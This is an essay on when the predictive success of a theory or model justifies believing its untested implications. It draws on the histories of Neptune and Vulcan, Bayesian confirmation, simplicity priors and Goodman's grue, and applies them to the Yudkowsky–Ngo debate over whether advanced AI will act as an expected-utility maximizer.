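# When the Predictive Success of a Formal Framework Justifies Belief in Its Untested Implications

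## The inference and the ideas needed to judge it

A formal framework is a theory, theorem, fitted law or mathematical model that people use to describe or predict something. Newton's theory of gravity is one, and so is a formula for how the errors of an AI system shrink as the system grows. Any framework worth having covers more cases than anyone has checked. An astronomer who has tested a law of gravity on seven planets can use it to calculate what an eighth would do. A claim of that sort, about cases in which nobody has checked the framework, is an untested implication. People who believe such a claim because of the framework's past success reason like this:

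1. The framework correctly predicted the cases that people checked.
2. The framework also implies U, which nobody has checked.
3. So believe U.

Both premises can be true while U is false, so the last step does not follow by logic alone. People still have to take such steps, as engineers do whenever they build a bridge that is not a copy of an old one. The difficulty is telling good instances from bad ones. Nineteenth-century astronomy has an example of each, both produced by one man using the same theory and method.

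### Neptune and Vulcan

According to Newton, every body attracts every other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. By 1800 that law accounted very well for the motions of the planets. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, proved harder to explain. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard showed that an orbit could fit either the sightings made before anyone knew Uranus was a planet or the later ones, but not both.

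*The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier's list of the explanations that had been suggested for Uranus's motion: resistance from the ether, a large satellite, an unknown planet, or a law of gravitation that holds less exactly so far from the Sun. The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel worked seriously on changing the law. According to *That star is not on the map* (Krajnović, 2021), he supposed that Saturn might pull on Uranus as if it had a different mass than when it pulled on the Sun. He dropped the idea in 1823 because the mass he obtained for Saturn's pull on Uranus conflicted with the mass needed to explain its effect on Jupiter.

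Le Verrier kept the law and proposed that an eighth planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. He used the errors in Uranus's calculated positions to work out where that planet would have to be, and on 18 September 1846 he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory asking for a search. The letter arrived on 23 September. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune about one degree from the predicted position.

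This was a triumph, but a narrower one than it looks. The letter also gave the new planet a mean distance of 36.154 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a period of 217 years, and a mass 1/9,300 of the Sun's. Neptune's actual mean distance is 30.07, its period is about 165 years, and its mass is roughly half what Le Verrier calculated. His orbit was close to the real one along the stretch that mattered for the observations of Uranus but diverged from it elsewhere, so an astronomer using it to point a telescope a century later would have missed the planet badly.

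The next case was Mercury, whose orbit is an ellipse. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly advances around the Sun, and astronomers measure this advance in arcseconds, each 1/3,600 of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier compared Newtonian theory with 397 observations made at Paris and 14 passages of Mercury across the Sun's face. According to Ni (2005), in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, he found an advance of 38 arcseconds per century that the other planets could not account for, and in 1882 Simon Newcomb, with better data, raised the figure to 42.95. The modern accounting that Berche and Medina reproduce starts from an observed advance of 5,599.74 arcseconds per century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis produces about 5,026 of these and the pull of the other planets about 531, which leaves 42.56, with an uncertainty of 0.94.

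Le Verrier did not think this small remainder was an error. Adding the 38 arcseconds made the fit to the observations so good that he could not doubt the remainder, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). He would question the law of gravity only as a last resort, so he inferred that unseen matter lay inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported a black dot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier took it for the missing planet, and in January 1860 he announced Vulcan to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

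Vulcan does not exist. Astronomers searched for it during many eclipses, and images from two NASA spacecraft have since ruled out anything wider than about six kilometres in the region where such a body could keep a stable orbit. The planet Le Verrier proposed would not have explained Mercury's orbit anyway. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, simulated a thousand years of the solar system under Newton's law. Mercury's perihelion advanced by 532.03 arcseconds per century without Vulcan, and by 533.61 with a Vulcan of the mass Le Verrier proposed, a seventeenth of Mercury's, in the most favourable stable orbit. The observed figure is 575.31. To close the gap, Vulcan would need about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and observers could then have seen it about as easily as they see Mercury.

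Others tried adjusting the law of gravity. Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's predicted orbit would match observations if gravity fell off with the power 2.00000016 of distance instead of exactly 2. The same exponent gave wrong results for other planets.

The answer came from Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Under an exact inverse-square force from the Sun alone, a planet returns to its nearest point after exactly one full turn, so the ellipse closes on itself. In general relativity the Sun's mass curves space and time, which adds a small correction to Newton's force, and Mercury has to travel slightly more than a full turn before it is at its nearest again. The extra angle per orbit, in radians, is

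24π³a² / (c²T²(1 − e²)),

where a is half the long axis of the orbit, T the time the planet takes to go round, e a measure of how stretched the ellipse is, and c the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Nothing in the formula can be tuned to Mercury's anomaly, because astronomers and physicists had measured all four quantities for other reasons. Einstein presented the result on 18 November 1915, when the accepted size of the gap was 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, also describe an earlier attempt: in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had done the calculation with a draft of the theory, in which the formula has 10 in place of 24, and that yields only 18 arcseconds.

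Newton's theory had a better record in 1859 than in 1846 because it now included the discovery of Neptune, so the record alone gave more reason to believe in Vulcan than it had once given to believe in Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the two cases to illustrate the French physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as which bodies are present or how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure does not show which. The mistake was the assumption that there were seven planets in the case of Uranus, and the law itself in the case of Mercury. The law was just as false in 1846, when it led to the discovery of a real planet, so a framework can be false even if one of its untested implications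 turns out to be true.

### What success means for a theorem, a fitted law and a model of minds

Newtonian gravity is a physical theory supported by three centuries of measurement. Most of the frameworks used in arguments about AI are not physical theories, and "success" means something different for each.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that any real system satisfies them. For example, it is a theorem that if one planet orbits one sun under an exact inverse-square force, and nothing else acts on it, the planet follows a closed ellipse and its perihelion stays fixed. Mercury's perihelion moves because other planets pull on it and the force on it is not exactly inverse-square. The theorem is still true, but Mercury doesn't satisfy its assumptions. Applying a theorem to a real system therefore requires a bridging premise, which is the claim that the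 system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Checking the proof again, even by computer, doesn't support this premise, which needs evidence about the system itself.

A fitted law is a formula whose constants someone has chosen to match data. It succeeds when its errors are small, and the success is more impressive when the data played no part in the fitting. Even then, the law can fail on further cases. The Titius–Bode rule puts the planets at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun (Mercury sits at 0.4, and n counts up from 0 at Venus). Its makers fitted it to the six planets they knew. It then gave 19.6 for Uranus, whose real distance is 19.2, and 2.8 for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, where Giuseppe Piazzi discovered the small body Ceres in 1801. But it gives 38.8 for Neptune, whose real distance is 30.07. Le Verrier had used the rule as a guide to Neptune's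 distance, which helps to explain why the orbit he predicted was too large. The bridging premise for a fitted law is that whatever produced the pattern in the old cases is still at work in the new ones, and nobody could say what produced the Titius–Bode pattern.

Success for a model of how minds work usually means reproducing behaviour. Suppose a model treats a commuter as someone who minimises travel time, and it predicts her route correctly every morning for a year. She may be comparing routes, or she may be following a habit that happens to be fast. Both accounts predict the same route until the road closes. Then the first implies that she will take the quickest detour, and the second that she may well sit in the queue. An as-if model reproduces behaviour, with no claim that the system works that way inside. Believing its implications for the closed road requires a bridging premise about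 what goes on in the commuter's head, and a year of ordinary mornings gives little evidence about that premise.

### Probability, expected utility and loss

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming that B is true. Suppose a bag holds ten coins, nine fair and one with heads on both sides. The probability of three heads in a row is 1/8 given a fair coin and 1 given the two-headed coin.

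Bayes' theorem turns such probabilities round, from the chance of the evidence given a hypothesis to the chance of the hypothesis given the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Someone draws a coin from the bag without looking, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Before the tosses, the probability that it was the two-headed coin was 0.1. The overall probability of three heads was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8, or 0.2125, so the probability that the coin is two-headed is now 0.1/0.2125, or about 0.47. The tosses support the hypothesis that it is two-headed by the usual Bayesian standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) states as P(H | E) > P(H). But the hypothesis is still slightly more likely to be false than true. Evidence can therefore raise a hypothesis's probability (incremental confirmation) without making it high (absolute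 confirmation), and this distinction matters a good deal for untested implications.

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a walker rates staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 8, and getting wet at 0, and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, since the walker stays dry whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so taking it is the better option. If the chance of rain drops to 10 per cent, leaving it rises to 9 and becomes the better option. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest expected utility. The axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern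 give the conditions under which an agent's preferences allow this description.

Loss measures a language model's error in predicting text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so it is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over a vast amount of text. Lower loss means better prediction of text, but it does not necessarily mean better performance on a downstream task, one that people care about, such as answering medical questions.

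### Three arguments about AI and three views of the inference

The first argument starts from coherence theorems, which are said to show that agents who are not expected utility maximizers can be led into dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another the agent could have taken. The conclusion drawn is that highly capable AI systems will be maximizers that pursue goals across many situations. The second argument concerns scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. It holds that because these laws have predicted the loss of models larger than those used in the fitting, they also show what far larger models will be like. The argument from Bayesian models is that because a model built on Bayes' theorem predicts an agent's behaviour well, the agent really does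 hold and revise beliefs in the way the model describes.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much past success can justify in cases like these. On one view, a simple theory that fits a wide range of facts has probably captured something real, and its untested implications deserve belief too. On a stricter view, advance predictions, which are stated before the result is known, count for much more than accommodation, which is fitting a theory to known results. On the most cautious view, success justifies belief only in the implications that have passed tests and in the parts of the framework that those tests depended on.

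Le Verrier used Newton's law to predict two planets, Neptune in 1846 and Vulcan in 1859. By 1859 the law was known to be simple and to fit a wide range of observations, and its prediction of Neptune was one of the most famous advance predictions in science. The first two views, applied without further care, therefore both support belief in Vulcan. A strict follower of the third would have withheld belief in both planets.

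## The case for trusting a simple theory beyond its tests

In 2021 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo held a written debate about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had warned for years that such systems would be extremely dangerous, and Ngo asked why anyone should be so confident about machines that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky's answer relied on expected utility, in a broader sense than economists use. He predicted in the transcript that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the ways the future might go. It will then, at least roughly, multiply those weights together to divide limited resources among competing plans. Nobody had tested this prediction, and Yudkowsky believed it largely because the theory behind it was simple and already fitted the minds people knew.

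### A simple pattern in a large brain

Ngo argued that evolution shaped human planning for an environment that has mostly disappeared. He thought that if people still plan well in the modern world, it is because they can reflect on their own planning or because the two environments are strongly similar. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that although the human brain is large, the coherence in it is simple, and a very simple pattern can carry over to new cases that only weakly resemble the old ones.

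Yudkowsky's main example was the Moon landings. Ngo had asked whether the successful predictions of economics were important evidence for expected utility, and Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was "much deeper evidence". Natural selection trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they also went to the Moon. If selection had given humans a separate habit for each ancestral problem, those habits should have been useless for getting there. Instead, people chose an outcome that nobody had reached, worked out the steps to reach it, and put money and labour into them. On this reasoning, the landings are stronger evidence than a correct forecast about shoppers because they are much further from the conditions that shaped the brain.

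Yudkowsky also argued that people have little choice but to reason this way. He counted natural selection and humans as the only two major examples of general optimizers, which are processes that can steer towards outcomes across many kinds of problem. Anyone who won't draw conclusions from these two examples will still have expectations about AI, but they will come from unstated theories. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who should still try to work out which way is north, but with less confidence than someone who has a map.

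John Wentworth, another AI researcher, supported him in the comments on the dialogue. Wentworth wrote that some theories make nontrivial predictions in many classes of new cases, and that such theories have a pattern people can learn to recognise. They can learn it by studying subjects such as physics and economics and looking for applications unlike the ones in the textbook. He admitted that he had no quick way to show anyone else the pattern. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether someone has learned to recognise it or is just overconfident, which is partly why Ngo kept asking for predictions made in advance.

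### Success as an unlikely coincidence

Philosophers of science have a more general argument for the same kind of trust. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, states this argument in probabilities. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it succeeds. P(S | T) is high, and P(S | not T) is very low, since a false theory would need a lot of luck to succeed. Supporters of the argument conclude that P(T | S) is high.

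The philosopher Colin Howson objected that this conclusion does not follow without P(T), the share of theories that are true. Suppose true theories succeed 95 per cent of the time and false ones 5 per cent. If one theory in a thousand is true, Bayes' theorem gives a successful theory only a 0.019 probability of being true, because false theories that succeed by luck far outnumber true theories that succeed. With these success rates, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false only if P(T) exceeds 5 per cent.

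Defenders reply that scientists do not pick theories at random. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019), for example, restricts the argument to well-established theories. Dyck also discusses a condition from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann under which nobody needs to know the base rate. The probability that a successful theory is false can't exceed the success rate of false theories divided by the success rate of all theories. A successful theory is therefore more likely true than false if theories overall succeed more than twice as often as false ones. If 5 per cent of false theories succeed, more than 10 per cent of all the theories scientists test must succeed to meet this condition. Estimating the overall success rate requires counting failures too, and famous theories are a poor sample because success made them famous.

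Howson's objection matters for Yudkowsky's case. In the comments, Ngo listed other sweeping ideas that people have applied to advanced AI, including capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution. Each can seem to explain a great deal, but if most of them are wrong about AI, seeming to do so is weak evidence that any one of them is right.

A theory can overcome a low base rate by explaining facts of very different kinds. The nineteenth-century philosopher of science William Whewell called this the consilience of inductions. He thought that correctly predicting more facts of the kind a theory was built on is good evidence for it, but that explaining a different kind of fact, which nobody had in mind when framing the theory, is far better evidence. His chief example was gravity. Newton's inverse-square law explained how the planets' periods depend on their distances, and it turned out to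 explain the elliptical shape of their orbits too. Universal gravitation, which astronomers had inferred from the disturbances of the Moon and planets, also explained the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. His other main example was the wave theory of light. Thomas Young calculated the length of a light wave from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result nearly matched his earlier one from the colours of thin films.

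Consilience can greatly raise a theory's probability. Suppose a false theory has a one in five chance of fitting any new kind of fact, a true theory always fits, and the kinds are independent. The chance that a false theory fits five kinds is then 1 in 3,125. If a theory with an initial probability of 0.001 fits all five, its probability rises to about 0.76.

Whewell added that true theories get simpler as they are extended to more facts, while false ones need a new part for each new class of facts. Supporters of the particle theory of light had to give the particles "fits" to explain thin films, then "sides" to explain polarization, and then special forces to explain crystals. Whewell claimed that no theory in the history of science had turned out to be false once it was supported by consilience. Mercury's orbit later showed that his best example, Newton's law of gravitation, was not exactly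 true, though the error was small enough for the law to remain approximately true. Consilience is therefore good evidence that a theory is approximately true, but an untested implication may depend on what the approximation leaves out.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's theory is also less varied than it looks. His two examples, natural selection and humans, are not independent, because natural selection made humans. Hunting, markets and Moon landings all come from one species with one kind of brain. The Moon landings show that a pattern of planning survived a drastic change of environment while the brain stayed much the same, but moving from humans to AI changes the brain as well.

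### What extra bits cost

Part of Yudkowsky's case is that the pattern is simple. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mathematical way to reward simplicity, in which a forecaster considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight.

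Neth's example is a string of ten zeros. One program prints zeros for ever. Another prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, so it needs a counter and an instruction to switch. Suppose the second program is k bits longer. Before any data arrive, it is 2^k times less probable. Both programs predict the ten zeros with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem seeing them leaves the ratio alone:

P(no switch | data) / P(switch | data) = 2^k × 1.

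If k is 10, the plain rule is 1,024 times as probable as the one that changes at the edge of the data, and if k is 20, about a million times. The data have ruled out programs that switch earlier, but the preference for an eleventh zero over a one comes entirely from the starting weights.

This argument is powerful against any one rule that switches, but much weaker against all of them together. Suppose it takes 3 bits to say that a switch happens and what it does, and 10 more to say which of the next 1,024 positions it happens at. Each such rule has 1/8,192 of the plain rule's weight, so all 1,024 together have an eighth of it. If these are the only candidates, the probability that the plain rule holds throughout is 8/9, which is high but far from certain.

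A simplicity prior can also rank only the theories being compared, as the history of gravity shows. Asaph Hall's exponent of 2.00000016 needs eight more decimal digits than Newton's 2, or about 27 bits at 3.3 bits a digit, so a simplicity prior would have favored Newton's law by a factor of more than a hundred million. Hall's law did turn out to be wrong, but so did Newton's. General relativity was a different theory rather than Newton's law with an exception added for Mercury, and it wasn't among the options when people in the nineteenth century compared Newton's law with patched versions of it.

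In these terms, Yudkowsky's claim is roughly that "plan coherently" has a shorter description than "plan coherently, but only on the savanna". We can use this to predict what training will produce only if the description is also short in the terms the training process uses, and training favours short descriptions.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why the choice of terms matters in *The New Riddle of Induction*, where he defined a new word, "grue". Something examined before a certain time t is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for emeralds first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

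Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words one starts with. If one starts with "green" and "blue", the definition of grue has to mention a time. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of green mentions a time.

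The same thing happens with programs. Neth points out that a "gruesome" programming language can make a sequence of zeros followed by ones simpler to write than a sequence of all zeros. Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution. The factor of 2^k is correct arithmetic, but changing the language changes k and can reverse its sign.

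Defenders of simplicity priors reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A fixed program, a sort of dictionary, can translate any general-purpose language into any other. If the dictionary takes at most c bits in either direction, the length of each hypothesis changes by at most c, and the gap between two hypotheses by at most 2c. A 50-bit dictionary therefore can't reverse a gap of 200 bits. But the gap between green and grue is only a few bits, about the size of the dictionary entry for "grue", so a change of language can easily reverse it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson likewise separates a language's fixed overhead from the rate at which descriptions grow as a problem gets larger, though he does not think this solves Goodman's riddle.

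Forecasters using different languages also almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Neth replies that this gives no reason to prefer green to grue after any finite number of emeralds, and *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that the choice of language can outweigh any finite body of data. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, who defend Solomonoff's approach in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), suggest giving the forecaster existing scientific knowledge first, so that it never lacks data. This works well for emeralds, because chemists know a lot about what makes them green and none of it involves a date. We know much less about a new kind of mind, so the suggestion helps less there.

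It is also unclear whether simplicity makes Solomonoff's method work. Sterkenburg attributes the method's reliability to its keeping some weight on every hypothesis in an enormous class, which lets the data favor the right one however the hypotheses are ranked at the start. No computer can run the full method. Putnam proved in 1963 that any computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence. Each digit of that sequence is one that the forecaster, given the earlier digits, considers no more likely than not. A program can generate the sequence by running the forecaster, and the forecaster never does better than chance on it.

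One response to grue is that some properties are more natural than others. On this view, green things really resemble each other, but a green emerald examined before t and a blue one not examined before t don't resemble each other just because both are grue. I think most readers will find this hard to deny for colours.

The appeal to natural properties is harder to apply to minds, where there is no agreed list of them. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, meaning that people should project "green" rather than "grue" because they have used it in far more past predictions. This describes good practice, but it doesn't explain why predictions that use entrenched words should come true. Entrenchment also favours familiar words such as "goal" and "preference", whose track record comes almost entirely from humans and other animals.

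Goodman gave a plainer example of the same difficulty. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the other men are. The two generalizations have the same form and are about equally simple, so people have to tell them apart by knowing which things tend to be alike. To extend a theory of planning from humans to AI systems, people need to know that the two are alike in the way pieces of copper are.

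### Whether expected utility resembles thermodynamics

Physicists reject designs for perpetual motion machines without building them, which is about as much trust as anyone places in an untested implication. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if AI were a matter of thermodynamics, he would say that nobody can build such a machine, and the debate would be over. But he claimed only that things look a certain way with AI, and that people should watch for surprises.

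A commenter writing as dxu explained where confidence in thermodynamics comes from. The first law, that energy is conserved, follows from a theorem by Emmy Noether if the laws of physics are the same at all times. If gravity were weaker at noon than at midnight, for example, someone could lift a weight at noon, drop it at midnight, and gain energy every day. An inventor who claims to get energy from nothing is in effect claiming that the laws of physics change over time or that the derivation contains a mistake. The second law says that entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase. Dxu traced it to the universe having begun in a state of very low entropy, with no matching constraint on how it ends. On dxu's view, a strong enough case of this sort outweighs general worries about whether a theory has made enough advance predictions.

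Thermodynamics also sets numerical limits. No heat engine can turn more than 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where the temperatures are in kelvins. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins can therefore turn at most 50 per cent of its heat into work, whatever its design. An engineer can measure both temperatures and calculate this limit before switching the engine on.

Expected utility can also be derived, from the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. But while measurements across physics support the premises behind the first law, it is disputed whether a trained AI system satisfies these axioms. There is also no equivalent of the thermometer for measuring what an agent values. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. An observer can always make the theory fit by adding honour to the list of things the agent values, but only after seeing the choice.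 Wentworth sketched something closer to a physical law, in which biologists would assign values to the chemicals in a bacterium and predict which reactions the cell suppresses, but knew of no experiments that had tested it.

To be trusted as thermodynamics is, the theory would need a way to infer an AI system's values from one set of observations, and a limit on how far the system's choices elsewhere could depart from those values. It would also need a derivation that starts from facts about training and ends with systems that satisfy the axioms. Yudkowsky later asked for the bridging premise when he wrote that the proper question is how people know that a real thing ends up close to the abstraction. Simplicity and wide support are good reasons to look for that premise and to take the theory's prediction seriously in the meantime, but they can't replace the premise.

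Even a theory that is right about its own subject can mislead people about what will happen. In 2008 Yudkowsky was arguing that AI could scale far beyond human ability by improving its own design. Much of the progress that followed came from the simpler method of training neural networks with far more computing power. He told Ngo that his argument had not been false, but that other things were also true and had happened first. Ngo answered that any such forecast needs a further premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed that people should learn to state this premise explicitly. Thermodynamics can rule out perpetual motion machines without that premise, because it holds whatever else engineers invent. Expected utility could correctly describe the most capable AI systems people ever build and still be of little use for predicting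 the ones that come before them.

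## The case for demanding predictions made in advance

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo distrusted human judgement more than expected utility theory. He said people easily overestimate how much the data support a theory that fits them elegantly, and that people smarter than either of them had made this mistake. He thought science had found roughly one reliable protection, which is to make falsifiable predictions and check them. He also found it strange that a theory with such strong implications about machines nobody can examine yet should yield no new predictions about things people can examine now. People have derived a range of novel predictions from evolution, which is also a powerful theory.

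### What counts as a prediction

Yudkowsky replied that expected utility makes plenty of predictions, but that people had already reached them by common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains human minds by natural selection and implies that people will enjoy sex. Nobody finds this impressive because everybody already knew it, but organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead, and Yudkowsky thought no other theory of the mind specifically rules that out. Expected utility similarly implies that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and try to get what they want in the ways they think are most likely to work. It also implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it.

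Yudkowsky said the theory makes the same kind of claim about things nobody can check yet. Ngo objected that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only when someone derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo agreed, but said they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly.

Much of the dispute over advance predictions is about human error in working out what a theory implies. The implications are a matter of logic, so someone who never made mistakes could give old data their full weight. But people working on a familiar case already know the answer, and they can bend the derivation towards it without noticing. If they write the prediction down before the result is known, the result tests the derivation as well as the theory.

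Yudkowsky then asked whether probability was a deep theory too and, if so, what novel prediction it had ever made. Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Someone about to toss 100 coins can use it to calculate that they have about a 96 per cent chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads. Yudkowsky replied that he should then get to count every optimization algorithm that uses expected utility, including the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He called this "cheap and indeed invalid" and doubted that it had much to do with what happens inside an advanced AI. Ngo thought such examples were better than nothing but relied on shallower properties of the theory.

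Yudkowsky's doubt was reasonable. A good stopping rule gets a house-hunter better results on average, and would do so even if no person or animal had ever followed it, so its success is no evidence about how minds work. The coin example has a similar limit, since the 96 per cent holds only if the coins are fair and the tosses independent, and the theorem can't establish either. Ngo needed a prediction about how real agents behave that people wouldn't have made anyway.

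Yudkowsky later argued in the comments that Ngo was applying one standard to both Newtonian gravity, which is a claim about the world, and probability theory, which is a tool for reasoning about it. He suggested that asking probability theory for a success comparable to the prediction of Neptune is like asking Newton to prove the worth of calculus by showing a valuable object it had produced. Ngo replied that calculus has a clear meaning wherever physicists apply it, but that expected utility is well defined only in limited artificial settings. He gave the example of fluid dynamics, which nobody takes to be a theory of the economy even though money flows and economies can be turbulent. Ngo saw advance predictions, like bets, as a way to tell a definite idea from an evocative metaphor.

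Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed less about how to act without advance predictions. Yudkowsky would have loved to have some, and Ngo accepted that he could continue without them, but with less confidence. Ngo objected that the lack of predictions was a major warning sign, and that Yudkowsky was ignoring it while denying that this kind of warning existed.

### Why the date could matter

Suppose a scientist sees a result, builds a theory to fit it, and then claims she predicted it. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about novel prediction, discusses a case like this and quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that such a lie would be like fabricating results. Presumably this is because she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. But the theory and the result are the same whether she lies or not, so it is hard to see where the extra support could come from.

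Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes are good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists should care about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes later explained why prediction only seems special. When someone proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data, they usually have some other reason for it, which adds to the support from the data. A guess made without such a reason gets no extra support from being made before the data were seen.

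The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that makes the case for prediction more precise. One person watches 99 coin tosses that come out in no obvious order, then recites the results and predicts heads on toss 100. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same list, but only the second person seems worth listening to about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if only one person in a billion can reliably foresee coin tosses, it is far likelier that the second person can than that they were lucky. The first person's list is no evidence of this ability, because they could have recited the 99 results correctly without it.

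Marc Lange changed one detail of this example. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people say that the next will be tails. Now it hardly matters which of them predicted the tosses in advance, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange thinks advance prediction helped in the original case because it showed that the results were connected even though they looked random.

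Lange's version helps explain why Yudkowsky and Ngo talked past each other. To Yudkowsky, human behaviour already looked like the alternating sequence of tosses, with a pattern anyone could see. Ngo said he was uncertain whether expected utility was a deep theory or a shallow one. Someone who doubts that the pattern is there has good reason to ask for predictions made in advance.

### Data that built the theory

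A strict rule that only counts evidence found after a theory was proposed, or counts earlier evidence for very little, gives the wrong result for one of the best-known tests in physics. Astronomers measured the advance of Mercury's perihelion decades before general relativity, so under this rule it could give Einstein's theory little or no support. Votsis (2014), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, considers this a failure of the rule, though he sees the sense behind it, because nobody can shape a theory to fit facts that nobody knows.

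John Worrall and others therefore judge evidence by whether the theorist needed the data to build the theory, rather than by date. Worrall gives an example from the wave theory of light. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour, but physicists can calculate it for sodium light from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The completed theory then fits those fringes, but this is no evidence that light is a wave, because the fringes were used to set the wavelength. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that does support the theory.

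Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This motion follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun and passes other planets on the way. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them until they fitted the observations. On Worrall's account, this old observation therefore supports Copernicus's central idea but not Ptolemy's.

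This standard is fairer to Yudkowsky than a demand for new data, since old facts about people could support expected utility as strongly as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. But those facts must not have been used to set the theory's free parameters. In Ngo's example, someone turns down money for the sake of honour. The refusal only sets the value that the person places on honour, so it is no evidence for expected utility. If that value then correctly predicts how much the person would pay to avoid a public lie, that is evidence, even if the payment happened years ago.

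### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the trouble with accommodation to overfitting, which can be measured. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits every data point perfectly has probably fitted the errors too.

Suppose a spring stretches exactly 2 cm for each kilogram hung from it. Someone measures it at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg and, because of small errors, gets 2.3, 3.8, 6.3 and 7.8 cm. The best straight line misses these points by up to 0.3 cm. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers where the line has two, goes through all of them. The true stretch at 6 kg is 12 cm. The line predicts 11.7 cm, and the cubic predicts −0.2 cm, which would mean the weight made the spring shorter.

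A formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike corrects for this by estimating how well a model will predict new data:

score = ln P(data | the model's best curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If measurements of the spring are typically off by 0.3 cm, the cubic's perfect fit earns it 1.1 points more than the line, but its two extra parameters cost it 2, so the line comes out 0.9 ahead.

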